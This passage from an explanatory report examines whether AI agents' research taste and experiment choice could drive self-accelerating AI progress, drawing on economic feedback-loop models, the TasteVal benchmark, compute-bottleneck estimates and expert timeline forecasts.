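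*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) used the same kind of model to explain a puzzle in drug research. Chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, and testing a collection of compounds has become about ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley calculated that when good candidates are rare, lowering the correlation between laboratory tests and results in patients by 0.1 can cancel out a tenfold or even 100-fold gain in the number of candidates tested.

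They also suggest why the tests may have become worse. A laboratory test that predicts results in patients well leads to good treatments, so researchers move on to diseases with less reliable tests. AI research could follow the same pattern if agents quickly use up the problems that have clear scores. But an AI company can usually find out within months whether an idea works at full scale, much sooner than a drug company can.

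### The wait for experiments

Even researchers with excellent judgement have to wait for their experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, but its computing power for experiments and training would grow only at the usual rate.

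The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. Amdahl's law implies that between 5% and 50% of the process would not speed up, if 900 times the labour makes the rest go 900 times faster.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Experiments speed up through better design | Experiments speed up through smaller scale |
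|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4–5 years | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | Less than from removing all bugs | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3–4 years | 2–5 times | "massively" |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1–2 years | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The researchers disagreed most about how much could be gained by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. TasteVal suggests that this underestimates the possible gain, because Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best human experts. But TasteVal's experiments fit on one processor, and these researchers had much larger projects in mind.

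Another researcher thought the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. Scaled-up research would then be more attractive than in the bell-curve example. With bell-curve quality and perfect tests, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the best one from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above average. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding a given value falls with the square of that value, the same increase makes the best idea ten times as valuable. The company still has to test enough ideas to find it.

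Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small and biased sample. Companies' spending provides other evidence, but it is ambiguous. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research computing from 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of computing power, but if it is below 1, that lack eventually holds research back however much labour a company adds.

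Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. They defined this number of experiments as

$$E=x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here the two *K*s are the computing power used for research and for training the company's main models, and *x* is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. A company that uses a third as much computing power for research as for training has enough for only a third of a full-size experiment. If runs a thousandth of the size are just as informative, *x* is 1,000 and the company can do 333 of them.

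The two estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, while a full-size experiment became more expensive as models grew. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which estimate is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

Their pessimistic estimate also treats *x* as fixed. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve predictions from small runs, which would increase *x*. Agents with good experimental taste could help with this, so better judgement might ease the shortage of computing power, even though the shortage also hampers it.

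The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose to a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The increase coincided with wider use of coding agents and more computing power, so it does not show what agents could have done without the extra computing power.

Some delays depend little on the number of chips. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, so a company that trains each model from scratch with the help of the last can complete at most about four generations a year. It could get around this limit by repeatedly improving one model after pretraining, but nobody knows how much the model would improve that way.

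### How far can small experiments be trusted?

Small experiments can be very useful for choosing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. About 80% of the time, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a model with 1 billion parameters. The smaller models used roughly 2% of the computing power. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an *r* of 0.81 in the formula for judges, slightly better than the stronger judge in the example.

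The accuracy varied by task. Small runs predicted results on one set of school science questions with very little computing power, but even the larger runs were little help in predicting results on a test of yes-or-no questions. The 80% figure may also not hold for a company's much larger models.

Ending experiments early also saves money, but it is safer for some questions than for others. Magnusson and colleagues found that unfinished runs predicted the better dataset as well as finished runs that used the same amount of computing power. Wen and colleagues, however, found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse before training ended, so an agent that stopped both runs halfway might choose the worse optimizer.

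Small tests can also make a good idea look less important than it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The researchers estimate a 77-fold advantage for the largest models of 2017 by extending a trend measured on models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

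A small test would still have favoured the transformer, but some ideas might fail such a test. One researcher in the Forethought interviews suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Scaled-up research could miss such methods if it discarded every idea that showed no early benefit, so somebody has to judge which disappointing results deserve a larger test.

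### Easy and hard improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only a share λ of the apples, those on the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach all of them. The share of apples left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

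where *x<sub>H</sub>* and *x<sub>A</sub>* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r<sub>H</sub>* and *r<sub>A</sub>* are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and, for the same money, find those ten times as fast as people do (rates of 1 and 0.1 per million dollars). The first $5 million spent on agents picks almost everything within their reach and leaves 40.4% of all apples. Another $5 million spent on agents picks less than half a percent of the apples, whereas the same money spent on people picks 16%.

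The company gets the most apples by paying for agents until another dollar would pick just as many if it went to people. This happens when spending on agents reaches

$$\bar{x}_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}$$

or $2.6 million in the example. All further money should go to people. A second team of identical agents would be nearly worthless, because it would look for the same apples as the first.

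If this model is right, each new generation of agents speeds up progress only briefly. Overall progress may still look smooth, because companies release new models often and human discoveries give agents new easy improvements to make. For instance, if researchers invent a new kind of optimizer, agents can tune its settings.

Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Muon, an optimizer invented by a human contributor, cut the training time by 21%. Two improvements that Cunningham and Shetty consider typical of AI systems' contributions each saved about 1% by making existing calculations more efficient. In a similar project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found around 20 that helped. Together, those changes reduced training time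 by about 11%, mostly by adjusting existing components.

Agents can now compete for records by running far more experiments than a person would. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200s, a type of Nvidia processor. Their best method needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

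People then seem to have moved ahead again. In a later test by Prime Intellect, the human record stood at 2,600 steps, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726. If both tests followed the same rules, people had found improvements that the earlier agents missed in 10,000 runs. But newer models closed more of the gap between the starting point and the human record, from 39% for Opus 4.8 to 54% for Opus 5 and 82% for Fable 5.

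These contests are weak evidence of how much human work the agents replaced. METR (2026) warns that this is hard to measure and that people mostly report agents' successes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that human contributors spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% of speedup. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, so better judgement about which ideas to try could save a lot of work.

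Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has relatively few easy improvements left for agents, because researchers need expensive experiments to find out whether a change works at scale. Pachocki is more optimistic because he thinks the field has often overlooked simple ideas. If many such ideas remain and a small run can confirm them, scaled-up research could bring rapid progress in pretraining, but good judgement will matter much more if each idea takes a very large run to confirm.

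The apple-picking model leaves out experimental compute and assumes that finding one improvement doesn't help anyone find the next. It also treats an agent's reach as fixed until a better AI model arrives. It therefore helps explain why a given agent stops making progress, but it cannot predict when agents will reach the top of the tree.

### People and AI together

AI agents do not need to match the best human researchers to speed up their work. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that AI's failures at independent research are weak evidence about how much it accelerates AI research. Paleka thinks companies would gain more for now by using AI to shorten the time between a researcher's idea and its result.

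Paleka lists tasks that would help with this:

- turning vague instructions into the code a researcher wanted
- running experiments and fixing minor problems
- finding suspicious logic in code and anomalies in data
- watching experiments and raising the alarm when something goes wrong

Companies can train models for these tasks without knowing how to score research taste. They can generate many examples with known answers, or record how their own staff do the work.

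Shorter waits for results may also improve human judgement. A researcher who sees the result of each choice after a week instead of a month can learn from about four times as many choices in a year. The benefit would be smaller if the researcher left the analysis to agents and stopped looking closely at the results.

Events since 2025 mostly support Paleka. AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, but it could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. Human-led research is already producing better models, while the other two routes need agents to do something they have not yet done reliably. If only a few years of work remain, human-led research therefore has the best chance of reaching advanced AI first.

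People may also stay useful because a good model has to do many things well at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. Lambert calls this a lucky find, and an agent trying only to raise the instruction-following score might have missed it.

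Agents were still well behind people at this work in spring 2026. Clark cites a test in which AI systems had to improve small language models through post-training. The best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by the models' human developers. But agents do very well when the goal is narrow. In another test, they had to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's models made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

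### What if an important idea is missing?

Advanced AI may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, such as a way for models to keep learning after their release. Lambert doubts that agents will find such ideas by improving scores. He argues that it took strategic taste, not the pursuit of a higher score, to decide to train GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning until it produced the reasoning model o1. TasteVal provides only weak support for this view, since neither the models nor the human experts invented anything.

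Clark replies that AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. He says researchers mostly take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, Pachocki describes a similarly simple process in which a company builds a large computer, uses it to train a model to predict a huge amount of data, and then applies other techniques to bring out the model's abilities.

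The history of AI partly supports both sides. Language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, according to one estimate that excludes growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues later accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in small models. They concluded that most of the improvement came from methods that work better at larger scales. Much of the apparent progress in ideas may therefore depend on growth in computing power.

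But humans invented the most important of those methods, the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, without which the gain would have been only about tenfold. Larger computers alone would not have replaced the transformer, although companies needed enormous ones to benefit fully from it.

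Cunningham and colleagues point out that this history may reflect what companies were looking for. Companies kept getting more computing power, so they had good reason to develop methods that worked best at large scales. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university researchers already do. If they found only methods that need larger computers, the company wouldn't benefit until it could build those computers.

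A missing idea need not come from a person. Clark doubted that AI would automate AI research by 2027, mainly because it had not yet shown transformative creativity. OpenAI's models have since begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which makes it more likely that an AI system could come up with the idea. Recognizing the idea would be harder than in mathematics, because an early experiment may not show its value.

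Clark says he will change his mind if no leading model can train its own successor by the end of 2028. He would then conclude that current methods are fundamentally deficient and that progress requires human invention. In that case, a company that had kept its best researchers choosing directions would be better placed than one that had relied on agents to improve its existing methods.

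## How much do forecasts depend on the quality of AI judgement?

Forecasts of when AI will outperform human experts range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. Forecasters disagree partly about how much each improvement in AI will speed up the next, which depends on how well AI chooses and interprets experiments. Two recent models of AI progress show how much difference this judgement makes, and TasteVal provides a measured rate of improvement that can be used in those models.

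### When progress feeds on itself

In the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms let a company train a more capable AI model with the same computing power, and that AI model then does more of the research that produces better algorithms. This loop may still slow down, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Even full automation of research would not guarantee what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep getting faster with a fixed number of people and chips.

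They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along a loop, so the acceleration is self-sustaining if

$$\rho\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here ρ is the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency grows in the long run for each 1% of growth in research effort. A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to reach the same capability. ε<sub>R,C</sub> measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and ε<sub>C,A</sub> measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

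Cunningham and colleagues set ρ to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their estimate of ε<sub>C,A</sub> implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

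With ρ at 1, a company that has doubled its efficiency needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same pace. Doubling efficiency corresponds to a gain of 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously. The actual increase seems to have been about 9% per point, since estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain 16 points later. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, which is too little to maintain the pace.

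Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changed, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

This model has no separate term for research taste. Cunningham and colleagues note that a lack of taste could weaken the link from capability to research effort, but leave the details to future work. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

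A second model derives a similar threshold and makes the role of evaluation easier to see. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Improvements compound if *a*χ/σ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Here *a* is the potential gain in research productivity from better AI, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly progress gets harder. If *a* is 1.5 times σ, the ratio is 0.9 when 60% of the gain survives and 1.2 when 80% survives. Companies can also cross the threshold together by learning from one another. Two companies with ratios of 0.6 each would jointly reach 1.1 if each also gained 0.5 from the other's improvements.

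### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The loop needs only the skills that improve AI, so progress could speed up in those skills but not in others. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. They think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mainly in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A narrow system might still discover something that helps across all skills, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

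Data is one reason other skills might lag behind. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. AI could help filter existing text, but for many kinds of work the useful records may not exist yet.

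Some evidence suggests that AI capabilities have accelerated unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This may be because the test, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, is too different from the tasks companies have recently trained models for.

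A self-sustaining acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and agents can improve only the first. Making the first process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55%, and even if it needed none, 50% would remain. Overall efficiency can at most double, adding about 4.5 points to the index before progress slows again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Whether a spurt continues could therefore depend on better judgement about hard-to-verify research.

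### The loop through revenue and chips

Another feedback loop can run without any improvement in AI's research taste. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to train still better models. According to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that the revenue loop is almost exactly at the threshold.

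The loop is probably weaker than that. Revenue grew partly for reasons other than capability, such as companies using more of their chips to serve customers. Spending on training would have to keep pace with revenue, and a chip shortage would raise prices. Construction can also stall, as it did when local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Most of the money still comes from investors rather than customers, so spending also depends on investors' confidence.

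### Taste in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model in which research taste is the main driver of a possible intelligence explosion. The model has three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, AI's research taste reaches the level of the best human researcher. In the third, fully automated research leads towards superintelligence, defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

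The group forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete, or the speed-up that AI gives programmers. The simplest method uses the speed-up. In summer 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The three methods gave similar dates.

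After that milestone, better coding matters less and less because a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments. Taste then determines how much the company learns from each one. In simplified form, the model says that software efficiency *S* grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=S^{-\beta}\times\text{taste}\times\text{experiments}$$

where β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles whenever effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) doubles. If *m* is greater than β, better taste alone makes each doubling of efficiency faster than the last, with no more chips and no better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

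For example, if β is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research effort as the one before. If taste improves 2.5-fold with each doubling, the next doubling takes 80% as long. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8, and they keep getting shorter until the technology approaches its physical limits. If taste improves only 1.6-fold, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last.

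The forecasters had to guess many of the model's parameters, including how fast taste improves. After seeing early TasteVal results, Eli Lifland raised his median estimate of that rate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Brendan Halstead, who also took the results into account, used 2.69, while Kokotajlo kept 3. The group also began accounting for the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

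### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models on TasteVal had doubled every 4.6 index points since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 before. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their own figure and ran the model again:

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | TasteVal's rate |
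|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They depend on several assumptions:

- The ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to design and interpret experiments.
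- The rate since December 2025 continues.
- Taste improves as quickly in commercial research as on TasteVal's tasks, which use one processor and have quick, reliable scores.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

The first assumption matters most, because TasteVal does not test how models choose problems, and nobody knows how quickly this strategic taste is improving. Suppose strategic and experimental taste contribute equally to the value of research, so that overall taste is their geometric mean. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points while strategic taste stays the same, overall taste doubles only every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo assumed, so the same measurement would make a taste-only singularity less likely.

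TasteVal's rate is uncertain even for experimental taste. The 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling includes Kokotajlo's original figure. But progress could speed up once companies train their models specifically for taste, which they may not have done yet.

### What if people still direct some of the research?

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the economic model. More capable AI then helps in two ways, because each chip running an AI researcher does more research work and each chip running experiments produces more progress. With their figures, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes roughly

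$$0.151\,s_E+\gamma\,s_K>0.154$$

Here *s<sub>E</sub>* is the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI, and *s<sub>K</sub>* is the share that goes to running AI researchers. The number 0.151 is TasteVal's rate of improvement per index point. The corresponding rate for AI researchers is γ, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3.

If a company spends nothing on people and divides its money equally between experiments and AI researchers, the γ it needs depends heavily on how fast taste improves:

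| Index points per doubling of the compute multiplier | γ needed |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (fast end of TasteVal's interval) | 0.08 |
| 4.6 (TasteVal's central estimate) | 0.16 |
| 8.8 (slow end of the interval) | 0.23 |
| 15.7 (rate before December 2025) | 0.26 |
| No improvement in taste | 0.31 |

If taste did not improve, even this fully automated company would fall just short with γ at the top of its estimated range. If taste improved at TasteVal's central rate, almost any value in that range would be enough.

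The loop is harder to sustain if a third of research spending still goes to people, because in this calculation they don't benefit from better AI. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the loop is then self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range for γ, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. For example, if people, experiments and AI researchers each take a third, even a γ of 0.3 gives only 0.150.

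This case is closer to how companies work now than full automation is. Staff made up about a third to a half of the development costs of the older models that Epoch AI examined, and OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments. The loop can sustain itself only if AI's taste improves and companies trust it enough to stop paying people to direct the research.

### Is progress already speeding up?

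OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, shows the sharpest change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, and in OpenAI's post Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one.

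The sevenfold change probably exaggerates the acceleration in AI as a whole, because pretraining loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces for the model to predict, between those models. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress if OpenAI did not correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, but thezvi doubts this.

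OpenAI itself credits automation with only a smaller part of the acceleration. Burtsev shows that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company can progress quickly by buying more chips, and a loop that has recently crossed the threshold may at first be too slow to notice.

The evidence from Anthropic is more direct, but the change is smaller. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that the pace there has about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up by October.

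METR also tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and later about 3.5 months for recent models. The change raises the implied annual growth in time horizons from 3.3-fold to about tenfold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

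Estimates of a single model's time horizon can be very imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR could not tell how much harder a task it could solve. METR's tasks are also well defined and easy to check, whereas in ordinary work goals may change and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well.

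Data from inside the companies suggests that this difference matters. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, although those tasks were much shorter than METR's longest horizon. OpenAI's and METR's figures come from different tasks and models, and OpenAI's success rate had risen quickly since March. But time horizons may be a poor guide to when AI can run a research project, because they are mostly measured on tasks with a clear goal.

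### Forecasts of different milestones

Forecasters use much of the same evidence to predict different events. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts when AI will match the best AI researchers, and then the best experts in every field. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave his estimates two weeks later in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

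The Forecasting Research Institute asked panels of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) about a much broader milestone. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
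| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
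| Superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. If acceleration stays narrow, AI could match the best AI researchers in 2028 and still take decades to outperform professionals in every occupation, because one difficult occupation is enough to delay the panels' milestone. Patel's second prediction conflicts more clearly with the panels' dates.

The forecasts were also made under different conditions. The AI Futures Project has since specified that its forecasts assume companies move as fast as is technically feasible. The panels gave their dates assuming that the milestone would arrive this century. They also answered in April and May, before AI's results in mathematics that autumn, which were a major reason Patel changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

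In a pilot study from August 2025, METR asked forecasters more directly about the feedback loop. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. A year later, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had already doubled, although this estimate used a different measure and covered only one company.

Forecasts also change when forecasters revise their models. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's effect on the speed of research. By the spring, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Using TasteVal's rate brings the median for superintelligence forward by 1.6 years, which is about as large as Kokotajlo's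 revision and smaller than the December one.
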